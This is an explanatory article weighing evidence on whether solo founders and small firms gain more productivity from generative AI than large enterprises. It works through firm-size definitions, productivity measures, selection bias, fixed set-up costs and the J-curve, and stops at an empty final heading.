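# Productivity gains from AI for solo founders and small firms compared with large enterprises

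## Firm size, productivity and how a gain is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Agents, a newer kind, also carry out tasks with many steps. Businesses of every size use generative AI, often through the same monthly subscription. Economists, business owners and officials disagree about whether people who work alone and small firms gain more from it than large enterprises do. Some argue that small firms gain more because AI gives them, for a few dollars a month, skills that only large companies could once afford to keep on staff. Others reply that the gains come from good data, training and reorganised work, which cost more than the subscription and which large firms can better afford.

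Suppose a sole trader who translates contracts, an accountancy firm of ten and an insurer with several thousand staff all buy the same AI subscription at the same price per user. The translator finishes each contract in half the time and takes Fridays off. The accountants take on more clients. The insurer handles the same number of claims with fewer people. Which gained most depends on what counts as a gain, and the usual productivity measures give very different results for the three.

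### What counts as a small firm

The translator is a nonemployer, a business with no paid employees. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025), the official count includes such a business if it is subject to federal income tax and takes in at least $1,000 a year ($1 in construction). The business need not be the owner's main source of income, so the category includes both full-time consultants and people who drive a taxi at weekends. Few people would call a self-employed hairdresser a founder. A solo founder is a person who starts a company without cofounders, and who may later hire thirty employees and so no longer be a nonemployer.

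Researchers in the United States usually define a small business very broadly, as one with fewer than 500 employees. By that definition, the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) counts 36.2 million small businesses and 21,041 large ones. About 29.8 million of the small businesses are nonemployers, and 86.7% of nonemployers are sole proprietorships. An average that gives every American small business equal weight therefore mostly reflects people working alone.

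European limits are much lower. Under the European Commission's *SME definition*, a micro firm has fewer than 10 staff, a small firm fewer than 50 and a medium-sized firm fewer than 250. Each class also has a ceiling on turnover or on the balance sheet, set at €10 million for a small firm. In its business statistics, Eurostat (2025), the EU's statistical office, classifies firms only by the number of people employed, including the self-employed.

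Limits vary within one country too. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) has a definition of "large" in its title that would take in many a restaurant. The same business can thus change class from one source to the next:

| Source | One person alone | 30 employees | 300 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA Office of Advocacy | small | small | small |
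| European Commission | micro | small | above the SME limit |
| U.S. Census Bureau, article on AI use | outside the survey | large | large |

The first column matters most for solo workers. The Census article draws on the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the main official source on AI use by American firms, which covers only businesses with employees (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Eurostat's figures on AI use cover only firms with at least 10 employees (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Both surveys therefore leave out the translator.

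### What counts as productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. In the handbook of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, output means real output, which is adjusted for price changes, and hours include those of the self-employed. For the business sector as a whole, the bureau measures output as value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the energy, materials and services they buy to produce it.

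Studies of single firms rarely have all this, so many use revenue per worker instead. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) cites a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries that measured productivity as sales volume per employee. Revenue per worker includes the cost of the goods a firm buys. A shop with four workers that buys goods for €900,000 and sells them for €1 million has revenue of €250,000 per worker but value added of only €25,000. Falling prices can also hide a gain in output. A researcher on a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis of nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls suggested that AI may be lowering the value of the things it makes abundant (Fortune, 2026). A designer who draws twice as many logos and sells each at half the price has doubled output, but revenue per worker has not changed.

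Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital leave unexplained. The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts from a model by the economist Robert Solow, Q = A × f(K, L), in which Q is output, K capital, L labour and A the technology that turns the two into output. Growth in A is what remains after subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

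If output grows by 5%, capital by 6% and hours by 1%, labour productivity grows by about 4%. If capital's share of income is 0.3 and labour's is 0.7, total factor productivity grows by 5 − 1.8 − 0.7 = 2.5%. The other 1.5 points of labour productivity growth come from giving each worker more equipment and software. Firm size affects this calculation in two ways. A large company that builds its own AI system adds to its capital, while a sole trader's AI subscription is a bought-in service, whose cost is already subtracted from value added. The calculation also relies on constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. If a large firm gets more than double, the extra output raises its measured total factor productivity, and someone may mistake this effect of size for a gain from technology.

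Profit, or revenue minus costs, can rise while output per hour stays the same, for example when a firm cuts wages or raises prices. For a nonemployer, profit is also the owner's pay. The U.S. Census Bureau's receipts figures do not show it because they are counted before expenses.

Many claims about AI rest on hours saved rather than on any of these measures. The FRED Blog, which the St. Louis Fed publishes, put the share of American work hours saved by generative AI at 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024, based on workers' own reports. An hour saved raises output per hour only if the worker uses it for more work or goes home. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and found that AI cut working time by 3.8%, but that time savings were almost uncorrelated with changes in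 output. Workers mostly took the saving as leisure on the job. Official statistics don't capture that benefit, because the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counts coffee breaks as hours worked. Researchers need a model and some optimistic assumptions to estimate productivity from hours saved. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* describes one such estimate, a "potential" 1.1% rise in US productivity between 2022 and the second half of 2024.

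### Two traps in revenue per worker

Suppose the insurer has 1,000 staff and revenue of €200 million, and cuts 50 jobs while selling as much as before. Revenue per worker rises 5.3%, from €200,000 to €210,526. The rise would be the same whether AI took over the work of the 50, the company paid an outside contractor to do it, or the remaining 950 staff worked 5.3% longer, in which case output per hour would not have changed.

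A translator who works alone cannot raise revenue per worker by cutting staff, so any growth in revenue counts as a productivity gain, whatever its cause. If revenue rises 15%, from $80,000 to $92,000, because the translator worked 1,840 hours in the year instead of 1,600, output per hour has not changed. A price rise or work done by a subcontractor could produce the same 15%. The measure can also miss a real gain. A translator who earns the same $80,000 in four days a week instead of five has raised output per hour by 25%, but revenue per worker is unchanged.

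Hiring makes the measurement problem worse. If the translator takes on an employee and revenue climbs from $92,000 to $120,000, revenue per worker falls by more than a third, to $60,000. The business also stops being a nonemployer, so the people whose businesses grow fastest with AI may drop out of the statistics on people working alone.

### The gain per adopter and the gain of a size class

Even with a perfect measure, "small firms gain more" could mean two things. The gain per adopter is the average change in productivity that AI causes in the firms that use it. The gain of a size class is the average change across all firms of that size, including those that don't use AI. If non-adopters gain nothing, the gain of a size class equals its adoption rate times its gain per adopter.

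Here are some invented figures:

| | Adoption rate | Gain per adopter | Average gain of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 20% | 6% | 1.2% |
| Large firms | 50% | 4% | 2.0% |

Small firms have the larger gain per adopter (6% against 4%), but large firms have the larger average gain when non-adopters are included (2.0% against 1.2%). Both comparisons are correct. An owner deciding whether to subscribe needs the gain per adopter, while the average across all firms is the right measure of whether small firms as a group are falling behind. With these figures, a third of small firms would have to adopt AI for the averages to match, assuming new adopters gain as much as early ones. They may gain less if the firms with the most to gain adopted first.

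A large firm can gain more in euros per person from a smaller percentage increase, because it starts from a higher level. Value added per person in 2023, calculated from Eurostat figures, was roughly €47,000 in firms with fewer than 50 people and €86,000 in firms with 250 or more. A 6% gain in the smaller firms would be about €2,800 per person, and a 4% gain in the larger firms would be about €3,400.

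That gap in productivity levels is older than generative AI. The OECD attributes the higher productivity of large firms to returns to scale, readier adoption of technology and easier access to finance and foreign markets. But the gap is an average, and headcount is a weak predictor of an individual firm's productivity. The OECD's *Labour productivity patterns across firm sizes* finds that differences among firms of similar size explain around 95% of the variation in productivity within an industry, and that medium-sized firms in business services often match or beat large ones.

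### Selection

The gain per adopter is hard to measure because firms choose whether to adopt, which creates a distortion called selection. Suppose that future adopters of AI earn €110,000 per worker and other firms earn €100,000. A year later, the adopters earn €121,000 and the others €104,000. Comparing the two groups only at the end gives a gap of €17,000, but €10,000 of it existed before adoption.

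Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025), in *Adoption of AI by Firms*, used German survey data to study which firms adopt AI. Among nearly 5,000 firms in 2025, a firm twice the size of another was about five percentage points more likely to use generative AI, other characteristics being equal. Firms with continuous research and development were about 35 points more likely to use it. Adopters were also younger and employed more graduates. Such firms would probably have outperformed others even without AI.

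Selection into AI adoption may be stronger in one size class than another, which can bias comparisons between them. If one in five small firms adopts AI and one in two large firms does, the small adopters may be less typical of their peers than the large adopters are. A study that ignores this difference would then overstate the gains for small firms more than for large ones.

One of the three main ways researchers deal with selection is to run a randomised experiment, which assigns the AI at random so that the two groups differ only by chance at the outset. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research by aleximas, describes a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, in which some had an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest had a standard business guide.

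Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. In the example above, it subtracts the other firms' rise of €4,000 from the adopters' rise of €11,000 and attributes the remaining €7,000 to AI. This is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard applied the method to 25,000 Danish workers.

An instrumental variable is something that makes people or firms more likely to use AI but affects their results in no other way. In trials with nearly 5,000 software developers, not everyone who was offered an AI coding tool used it, so Cui and colleagues used the random offer as an instrument to estimate the effect of using the tool. Researchers who rely on ordinary survey data have no random assignment, so they must argue that their instrument affects productivity only through AI use, which sceptics can always dispute.

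The experiments measured different outcomes in small and large firms. The Kenyan trial recorded the revenue and profit of whole businesses. The trials with developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another very large company mainly measured the number of code changes each person completed. More code changes per developer need not mean more output for Microsoft, since the changes may wait for review or add little that customers want. Czarnitzki and colleagues point out more generally that results for single tasks are difficult to translate into estimates for firms. A larger percentage gain in an experiment inside a big company than in one with shopkeepers is therefore not, by itself, evidence that big companies gain more.

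## The case that small firms gain more

People who expect small firms to gain more usually point to what small firms lack. In *AI Will Empower Small Business Owners, If We Let It*, the Cicero Institute, a policy group that opposes state regulation of AI, contrasts a Fortune 500 company with a five-person plumbing shop. The company has a finance team, an IT help desk and people to answer the phone, while the shop's owner is also the bookkeeper, "the marketing department, and the person under the sink". AI can do some of this office work, so it changes more for the plumber than for the company, which already has staff to do it.

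Small-business groups make the same case more boldly. In a RealClearMarkets article (2026), the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council credits digital tools with letting entrepreneurs "compete with companies many times their size". On *AI at Work*, the Connected Commerce Council's campaign site, Sarah Wells, who founded a bag company, calls AI tools "imperative" to its success.

In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024), Dinlersoz and Goldschlag cite other researchers' argument that generative AI can "in theory" help close the gap in technology and performance between small and large firms. They themselves think AI may not put small firms on an equal footing with large ones, but can give some small businesses an advantage and raise their productivity.

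Small firms have a lot of room to catch up. *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that small and medium-sized American firms are 47% as productive as larger ones, compared with an average of 60% in other advanced economies. But small firms were also behind when they got cheap laptops and online accounting, so the gap alone is not evidence that they will catch up. The case also requires reasons why AI should help small firms more than large ones.

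### Capability by the month

A firm that wanted software to answer customers' questions once had to collect data, hire people to train a model and pay for all of it before it could use the software. Now the AI company bears those costs and recovers them from millions of subscribers, so a sole trader can pay for one user and cancel the next month.

A large insurer can rent the same AI tool as a plumber at the same price per user, so low prices alone don't favour small firms. Small firms might still gain more where AI replaces poorer work or does work that nobody was doing. AI saves some time for an insurer whose trained writers already produce good letters, but for a plumber who never got round to answering enquiries, it brings in jobs that would have gone elsewhere.

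In a randomised experiment on a large cross-border shopping platform, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* that AI-generated descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose original description was missing or shorter than 50 words. Products with longer descriptions showed no significant increase. This supports the idea that AI helps most where little existed before, although large firms can have neglected product pages too.

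Renting should also let people start firms with less money and fewer people. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, argue that AI lets an entrepreneur work as "a small, multi-skilled team", so that "fixed costs fall, and entry accelerates". They tested this on more than 12 million firms registered in China from 2021 to 2024. Within each city, they compared small areas where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with areas where nobody had, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The areas with patents each gained about five extra new firms per quarter, which together made up about 6% of all new firms in the country. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, while fewer large ones started. New firms also had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams.

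This is the best evidence that cheap AI helps people start small firms, but it concerns the creation of firms, and a new firm may be no more productive than an old one. The study counts a firm as small if its registered capital is below 1 million yuan, regardless of how many workers it has. It also infers the effect of AI from local expertise and does not record which founders used AI.

### A fraction of a specialist

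A small firm may need a skill for only a few hours a week, which is too little to occupy a full-time employee. Suppose a firm of six people needs six hours of marketing work a week. If it hires a full-time marketer, it pays for 40 hours and wastes 34. A freelancer will sell six hours, but the owner has to find one, explain the business and wait for the work. So the owner writes the advertisements outside working hours, or they don't get written. A company with 400 staff doesn't have this problem, because it can keep a marketer busy all week.

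With an AI subscription, the small firm can buy the six hours of work, or twenty minutes. Dinlersoz and Goldschlag list websites, product descriptions, images and customer service among the tasks for which a small firm would otherwise need extra specialists or outside contractors. The Association for Enterprise Opportunity's *The Main Street AI Paradox* suggests that AI may be "a first source of additional capacity" for an owner without employees.

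PYMNTS's *Small Business, Big AI* quotes a business owner named Schlesinger, who had Google's Gemini play the customer while sales agents practised their answers. "It prepares my agents better and faster than any sales course," Schlesinger said. The benefit Schlesinger noticed was confidence, not a sudden jump in sales. That confidence may lead to more sales later, but it does not appear in revenue per worker now.

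So far, small-business owners have used AI much more readily for some kinds of specialist work than for others. Bowen (2025), in *Main Street Meets Machine Learning*, surveyed 1,480 small and medium-sized business owners who use the payroll company Gusto. Of those who had adopted generative AI, more than 80% had at least experimented with it for writing or research, but fewer than 40% had done so for more sensitive work such as analysing finances or customer data.

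A firm without a lawyer has nobody who can tell when the AI's legal advice is wrong. In a hypothetical case, using AI to draft a contract saves $500 each time, but one draft in a hundred contains a mistake that costs $40,000. The average loss from mistakes is $400 a contract, which leaves a small firm with a gain of $100. A large firm pays an in-house lawyer $100 to review each draft, and the lawyer catches nine mistakes in ten. Its average loss falls to $40, and its gain is $360. The large firm gains more from the same AI because it already has the specialist. It can also absorb a $40,000 loss that might put the small firm out of business.

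Many lawyers have made such mistakes in court by filing briefs that cite cases an AI invented. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found that about half of these lawyers were solo practitioners and another 40% worked in small firms. This would suggest that they are more careless than other lawyers only if they file less than about 90% of all briefs.

Those who argue that small firms gain more can reply that owners should choose tasks whose errors they can recognise. A plumber, for example, can tell whether a quote for a boiler is absurd. *Most Small Businesses Are Using AI* (Pham, 2026) advises owners to use AI to speed up work but leave final decisions to people. This advice is sensible, but it reduces the saving for solo founders because they must make every final decision themselves.

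### A decision in an afternoon

Small firms can start gaining from AI sooner because they have fewer internal steps to complete. A sole trader who learns that AI can turn site notes into a quote can try it and use it for a customer the same day. A claims handler at a large insurer with the same idea needs a manager's permission, the security team has to check where customers' data would go, and someone must write instructions for other staff. Many of these checks are worthwhile, but they take time.

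Gabriel Rodriguez, president of a family customs brokerage, says in FIU Business' *Leveling the Playing Field* that AI helps small and mid-sized companies move faster in a trade full of paperwork. According to a 2025 Fortune article, simple operations and agility also make generative AI easier to put to use, but the article covers companies with revenues of $50 million to $1 billion, which have their own security teams.

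A head start lasts if useful new features keep arriving; otherwise, the insurer eventually finishes its checks and catches up. If improvements in AI make an extra 2% gain available each year and the insurer takes a year longer than the sole trader to adopt each one, the insurer stays two percentage points behind. New firms also benefit from having no old procedures to replace. "An AI-first business today will have a tremendous advantage in five years," Briggs of the Small Business Administration told entrepreneurs at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Business Day 2026*. This forecast is about a firm's age as much as its size.

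An owner can decide quickly to use AI but still be slow to learn it, because the firm has no training department and learning takes time away from customers. In the Korean survey by Suh and Oh, about half of those who had used generative AI in the past week had saved roughly no time, and a small group spent more time on their work. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and 40% of this group attributed this to inexperience with the tools. An owner who spends 30 hours learning a tool that then saves five hours a week would need six weeks to recover that time.

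### Who keeps the saved hour

Suh and Oh found that Korean workers took most of the time AI saved them as leisure on the job. This suggests that many employees who finish an eight-hour job in six don't tell their manager, who would probably give them two more hours of work. Suh and Oh explain the finding with a simple model in which a salaried worker with a fixed amount to produce earns no more by producing extra, so it makes sense to use a faster tool to work less hard.

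A self-employed translator who saves an hour with AI has nobody to hide it from. The translator decides how to use the hour and keeps the benefit, whether as income from more paid work or as free time. This advantage weakens as soon as an owner hires staff. In the accountancy firm of ten, most of the people using AI are employees with the same reasons as the insurer's staff not to report the time they save, although the owner sits close enough to notice.

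However, a large firm that can measure effort better can ask employees to work the hours that AI saves them. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses time diaries from more than 120,000 Americans outside the technology sector, covering 2004 to 2023. After the release of ChatGPT, people in occupations more exposed to generative AI worked longer and had less leisure. The difference between occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure was 3.75 hours a week. In a separate test around the move to remote work in 2020, hours rose more in jobs more exposed to AI monitoring.

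These results do not quite contradict the Korean ones. Suh and Oh asked users how AI had changed their tasks, while Jiang and colleagues compared occupations by how closely their tasks resembled AI patents and did not know who used AI. In the American study's model, higher productivity lengthens the working day for self-employed people as well as employees, but better monitoring matters much more for employees. If monitoring spreads, the owner's advantage over a large employer shrinks.

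Competition may also pass the owner's gain on to customers. If AI halves the time a translator spends on a contract, rivals with the same subscription may compete until the price halves too. The translator then earns no more per hour, and the clients get all of the benefit. This is likely to happen sooner when a tool is cheaper and easier to rent, so the easy access that favors small firms in the first argument partly undermines this one.

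### One owner's week

An owner who works alone for 50 hours a week might bill 30 of them at $80 an hour and spend the other 20 on administration. If AI cuts the administration by a quarter, it frees five hours. If the owner bills clients for all five, weekly revenue rises 16.7%, from $2,400 to $2,800. The AI subscription costs perhaps $5 a week.

AI has saved only 10% of the working week, yet revenue has risen by 16.7%. The difference arises because the owner moves hours from work that earns nothing to work that earns $80:

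increase in billable hours = hours of administration saved ÷ billable hours before

A large insurer cannot move saved administrative time into work that earns money as easily as an owner who does both jobs. If AI saves a payroll clerk five hours, the clerk cannot spend them assessing flood damage, so the insurer has to find the clerk other useful work or employ fewer clerks.

Five hours is believable for an enthusiastic user. It matches the median saving that owners estimated for their own time in the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council's survey. Suh and Oh's average saving of 3.8% for recent users would give an owner who works 50 hours only 1.9 hours, enough to raise billable time by 6.3%.

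What happens to the five hours matters even more:

| What the owner does | Billable hours | Hours worked | Weekly revenue | Revenue per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 50 | $2,400 | $48.00 |
| Sells all five hours | 35 | 50 | $2,800 | $56.00 |
| Spends two of them checking the AI's work and sells three | 33 | 50 | $2,640 | $52.80 |
| Sells more, but each new job brings its own paperwork | 33.3 | 50 | $2,667 | $53.33 |
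| Finds no new customers and goes home early | 30 | 45 | $2,400 | $53.33 |
| Finds no new customers and spends the time looking | 30 | 50 | $2,400 | $48.00 |

The fourth case is probably more realistic than the second. The owner used to do 40 minutes of administration for every billable hour and now does 30. Because more billable hours mean more invoices and emails, billable time rises only to about 33.3 hours a week, an increase of 11.1%.

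The last two rows show the main limit, which is that without more customers, the time saved becomes leisure. An owner who wanted a shorter week has gained a good deal, but the business has not grown. Groves (2026), in *Big Tech's AI race will save small business owners time*, argues that most owners are short of customers. Groves runs Alignable, a network for small businesses whose members say that about 85% of their customers come through referrals. Groves also sells an AI assistant meant to produce referrals and declares the interest. Even without Alignable's data, the five saved hours can raise a plumber's revenue only if customers are waiting, because a plumber with too little work already had hours to sell.

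Using AI to chase customers can make things worse. Groves retells the story of Paul Birrell, a New Jersey owner whose automated system sent roughly 400,000 emails in three days, though he said he didn't have that many customers. A colleague at a large company might have noticed the problem on the first day.

Past a certain point, the owner's attention limits how much AI agents can get done. Suppose they complete ten tasks a day and the owner needs 15 minutes to brief and check each one. Over a five-day week that takes 12.5 hours, which is most of the time the owner used to spend on administration. Doubling the number of agents would double the output only if the owner could approve work twice as fast. A large firm can share the checking among many people, which a solo founder can't do without hiring someone.

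### What would prove it wrong

The most direct test would be to give the same AI tool to randomly chosen firms of one, ten and a thousand people in the same industry and measure value added per hour a year or two later. If the percentage gain per adopter were at least as large in the biggest firms as in the smallest, the view that small firms gain more would be wrong, at least for that tool and industry. Low use of AI among solo workers would not refute the view, because it concerns the gain per adopter, but it would count heavily against the view if many solo workers gave AI a fair trial and then dropped it.

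As evidence against this case, *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites 2024 research in which AI investment raised firms' growth, with the gains concentrated among larger firms. That research measured investment by the AI skills of firms' own employees, so it mostly concerns companies that build AI capability. The same result among firms that only rent AI tools would be much stronger evidence against the small-firm case. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the estimated gains tend to be larger for smaller and newer sellers, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter.

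Each mechanism can also fail separately. If firms with their own marketer gain as much from AI marketing tools as firms without one, using AI as a part-time specialist explains little of small firms' advantage. If large firms adopt new features within weeks, a shorter chain of decisions no longer gives small firms an edge. And if self-employed people with customers waiting turn no more of their saved time into paid work or shorter days than employees do, owning the business gives them no advantage in using AI.

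## The case that large firms gain more

The insurer and the translator pay the same price for an AI subscription, but people who expect large firms to gain more think the subscription is the smallest part of the cost. A plain subscription is enough for AI to draft a polite letter to a policyholder, but to get the content right it also needs the customer's policy, the history of the claim and the insurer's rules on what it pays for. Somebody has to connect those records to the AI, tidy them up, decide who may see what, test the results and teach the claims handlers a new way of working. Most of this costs about the same whether 20 or 2,000 handlers use the system, so a big insurer pays far less per person than a small one.

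According to Czarnitzki and colleagues, firms usually add AI to the cloud computing, data analysis and business software they already have, and larger firms can more easily absorb the costs of integration and training.

### The fixed-cost model

A simple formula shows why the number of workers matters:

yearly net gain per worker = (value of hours saved × share turned into output) − subscription − (set-up cost ÷ number of workers)

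Suppose AI saves each worker two hours a week for 48 weeks a year, and each hour is worth $40. The saved hours are worth $3,840 a year. If half of those hours turn into output and the subscription costs $360 a year, the firm gains $1,560 per worker before set-up costs.

Half may be a realistic estimate. Hazan cites a 2026 study by Workday, a business software company, in which checking and correcting the AI's output took up 37–40% of the time it saved. That leaves 60–63%, and workers may take some of that as longer breaks.

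The result then depends on the set-up cost:

| Set-up cost | 1 worker | 10 workers | 500 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | −$18,440 | −$440 | $1,520 |
| $500 | $1,060 | $1,510 | $1,559 |

If set-up costs $20,000, a firm needs at least 13 workers to make a net gain in the first year. If it costs $500, firms of every size gain, and the 500-worker firm is only $49 per worker better off than the ten-worker firm. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much set-up useful AI needs.

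The table includes the whole set-up cost in one year, which makes the results look worse for small firms. If the set-up stays useful for four years, it costs $5,000 a year, and the firm of ten gains $1,060 per worker each year, but the person working alone still loses $3,440 a year.

The table's figures also favor large firms, because they are based on one set-up serving all 500 workers. Scale helps only where many people can use the same set-up, and an insurer's claims, legal and marketing departments keep different records and do different work. If every team of ten needed its own $20,000 set-up, the firm of 500 would pay $1 million and lose $440 per worker, the same as the firm of ten.

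Owners may also turn more of their saved time into output than employees do. A sole owner who turned all the saved time into output would gain $2,980 with the $500 set-up, almost twice the large firm's figure, but would still lose more than $16,000 with the $20,000 set-up.

But nobody forces a sole trader to buy $20,000 of set-up. It is more realistic to let each firm choose. Suppose a plain assistant costs $500 to set up and saves the hours assumed above, while an assistant connected to the firm's records costs $20,000 and saves twice as many. Half the saved hours again turn into output:

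| Net gain per worker | 1 worker | 10 workers | 500 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | $1,060 | $1,510 | $1,559 |
| Connected assistant | −$16,520 | $1,480 | $3,440 |

The translator buys the plain assistant and gains $1,060, while the large firm buys the connected one and gains more than three times as much per worker. This is a better argument for the large-firm view than the first table, because here large firms gain more even though small firms also do well out of AI.

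### Who pays for the set-up

Large firms can spread the cost of setting up AI over more users. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, argue that when AI is simple for its users, someone else has to deal with the complexity. At the bank Morgan Stanley, an adviser receives a summary, a draft email and updated customer records about forty seconds after a client meeting, work that used to take thirty minutes. This now depends on data systems that satisfy regulators, procedures for managing the AI's risks, a searchable store of documents and an oversight group. A firm with three advisers could save the same half hour per meeting, but it would have far fewer meetings to spread the cost over.

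A software company could also do this work. Hasan and colleagues cite computer scientist Larry Tesler's principle that designers can move a system's complexity around but cannot get rid of it. Tesler thought that makers of mass-market software should take on the complexity because that saves time for millions of users. If the company that makes a plumber's invoicing software connects AI to the plumber's invoices, the plumber gets something like the connected assistant without paying $20,000. The software company still bears the fixed cost, but spreads it over all its customers.

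Large firms' data may also protect them less than they hope. Bloomberg, the financial information company, trained its own AI model mainly on its archive of financial news, filings and prices, and Hasan and colleagues note that it beat OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-3 on financial tasks. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, then beat Bloomberg's model at specialised financial work, and small firms could rent GPT-4 too. However, a rented model provides only general knowledge of a trade, so every firm still has to supply its own records, such as the details of a policyholder's insurance claim.

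Most firms that use AI buy it from others. Czarnitzki and colleagues report that in Germany, the share of AI-using firms that bought it rose from 60% in 2019 to 70% in 2023, while the share that developed their own stayed at around 15%. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was shallow at most firms and consisted mainly of subscriptions. Comparisons of small and large firms today therefore mostly involve firms using the same kind of off-the-shelf assistant, and may miss the gains that the large-firm view predicts.

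### Why productivity may fall first

Complementary investment is economists' term for spending on training, data, software or reorganisation that makes a technology more useful. Firms record much of it in their accounts only as a cost. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how this distorts measured productivity.

Suppose the accountancy firm of ten normally has value added of €1 million a year. In its first year with AI, the staff spend a tenth of their hours learning the tools and rewriting procedures, so value added drops to €900,000 and measured productivity falls by 10%. But the staff have produced new procedures, worth perhaps €100,000, which statisticians do not count as output. If they counted these, measured productivity would be unchanged.

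The next year, everyone goes back to serving clients, and the better procedures raise value added to €1,080,000. Measured productivity rises by 20%. This overstates the real gain, partly because the staff have returned to paid work and partly because the procedures now act as capital that nobody counts as an input. Over time, the error in measured productivity falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. It disappears once the firm's investment and its stock of such assets level off.

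Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. When a company's market value rises by more than its visible investment, they attribute the difference to assets such as training and new processes. In the version published in 2021, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that counting such assets tied to computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. The method relies on investors valuing companies correctly, and it cannot be applied to businesses without a share price, such as a self-employed plumber's.

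Productivity gains from a new technology can take decades to appear. Hazan recounts the economic historian Paul David's finding that electric dynamos arrived in the 1880s but did not measurably raise productivity across the economy until the 1920s. Before they could make full use of electric motors, factory owners had to replace multi-storey buildings designed around steam-powered drive shafts with single-storey ones.

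Large firms can probably survive a bad year more easily than small ones. A sole trader who loses a month of billing to reorganisation may struggle to pay the rent, but also has much less to reorganise.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the dip in American factories. They used Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021, so they studied older kinds of AI, such as cameras that spot faulty products. A one-standard-deviation increase in a factory's AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity at first. Stocks of half-finished goods also grew, which suggests that AI disrupted production and the dip was not just an accounting error. Early adopters that survived this period later grew faster on average.

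One of their results supports the large-firm case. In companies with several factories, labour productivity at factories without AI was about 40% higher if the company used AI at another factory. A firm with only one site can't gain in this way. But the 40% is an instrumental-variable estimate, and the same method gave an initial loss from AI of roughly 44%, which McElheran and colleagues think applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting. The size of the benefit to sister factories is therefore more doubtful than its existence.

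Past investment in technology does not always help a firm adopt AI. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, a survey of about 28,500 American factories, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that factories using cloud computing and predictive software were more likely to use AI, but those with older on-premises computer systems were not. A large firm may now have to replace technology that cost it millions.

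### What AI investment did before ChatGPT

In the 2010s, companies that wanted AI often had to hire people to build it. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and job advertisements to measure how the share of AI specialists changed at listed American companies outside the technology sector between 2010 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in that share was associated with 19.5% more growth in sales, 18.1% more in employment and 22.3% more in market value. The relationship was much stronger among companies that were already large, and Babina and colleagues think this is because large companies own more data.

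Fast-growing companies might have had more money to hire specialists. To account for this, the study used an instrumental variable, namely whether a company had recruited before 2010 from universities strong in AI research. Such companies later found it easier to hire AI graduates and grew faster.

The companies had used AI to develop more products and grow, but sales and staff grew almost equally, so sales per worker hardly changed. Total factor productivity didn't rise either. Babina and colleagues considered whether the companies were still in the dip of the J-curve, but AI investment made by 2014 had not raised productivity by 2018.

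Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years, but not in the decade before. They attribute the gains to "organization capital", the lasting knowledge a firm builds up by doing its own work. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, reports that American listed companies gained about one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year from 2018 to 2024 for each standard deviation of AI investment, and that the gain built up gradually over several years.

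The J-curve predicts a delay followed by a gain, so this result is good evidence that complementary investment matters. It is weaker evidence about firm size, because it comes from listed companies that hire AI specialists. Those companies are very different from a ten-person accountancy firm that subscribes to AI tools.

Firm size seems to matter less when researchers measure AI adoption by the products firms use rather than the specialist staff they employ. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) recorded when firms installed AI products and found that they patented more afterwards. The increase was not concentrated among larger firms. However, patents are only one route to higher productivity, and most sole traders never file any.

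Some evidence suggests that firms make complementary investments before they adopt generative AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared listed American companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, with those that had not. The researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. Buyers were larger, and by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, they had built up more research, software and overhead spending per employee. Economists use overhead spending as a rough measure of investment in management and organisation. Outside technology and research-heavy industries, the link between overhead spending and buying ChatGPT Enterprise was half as strong and no longer statistically significant. These differences also show only which firms buy AI, and those may not be the firms that gain most from it.

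### Whether large firms are too slow

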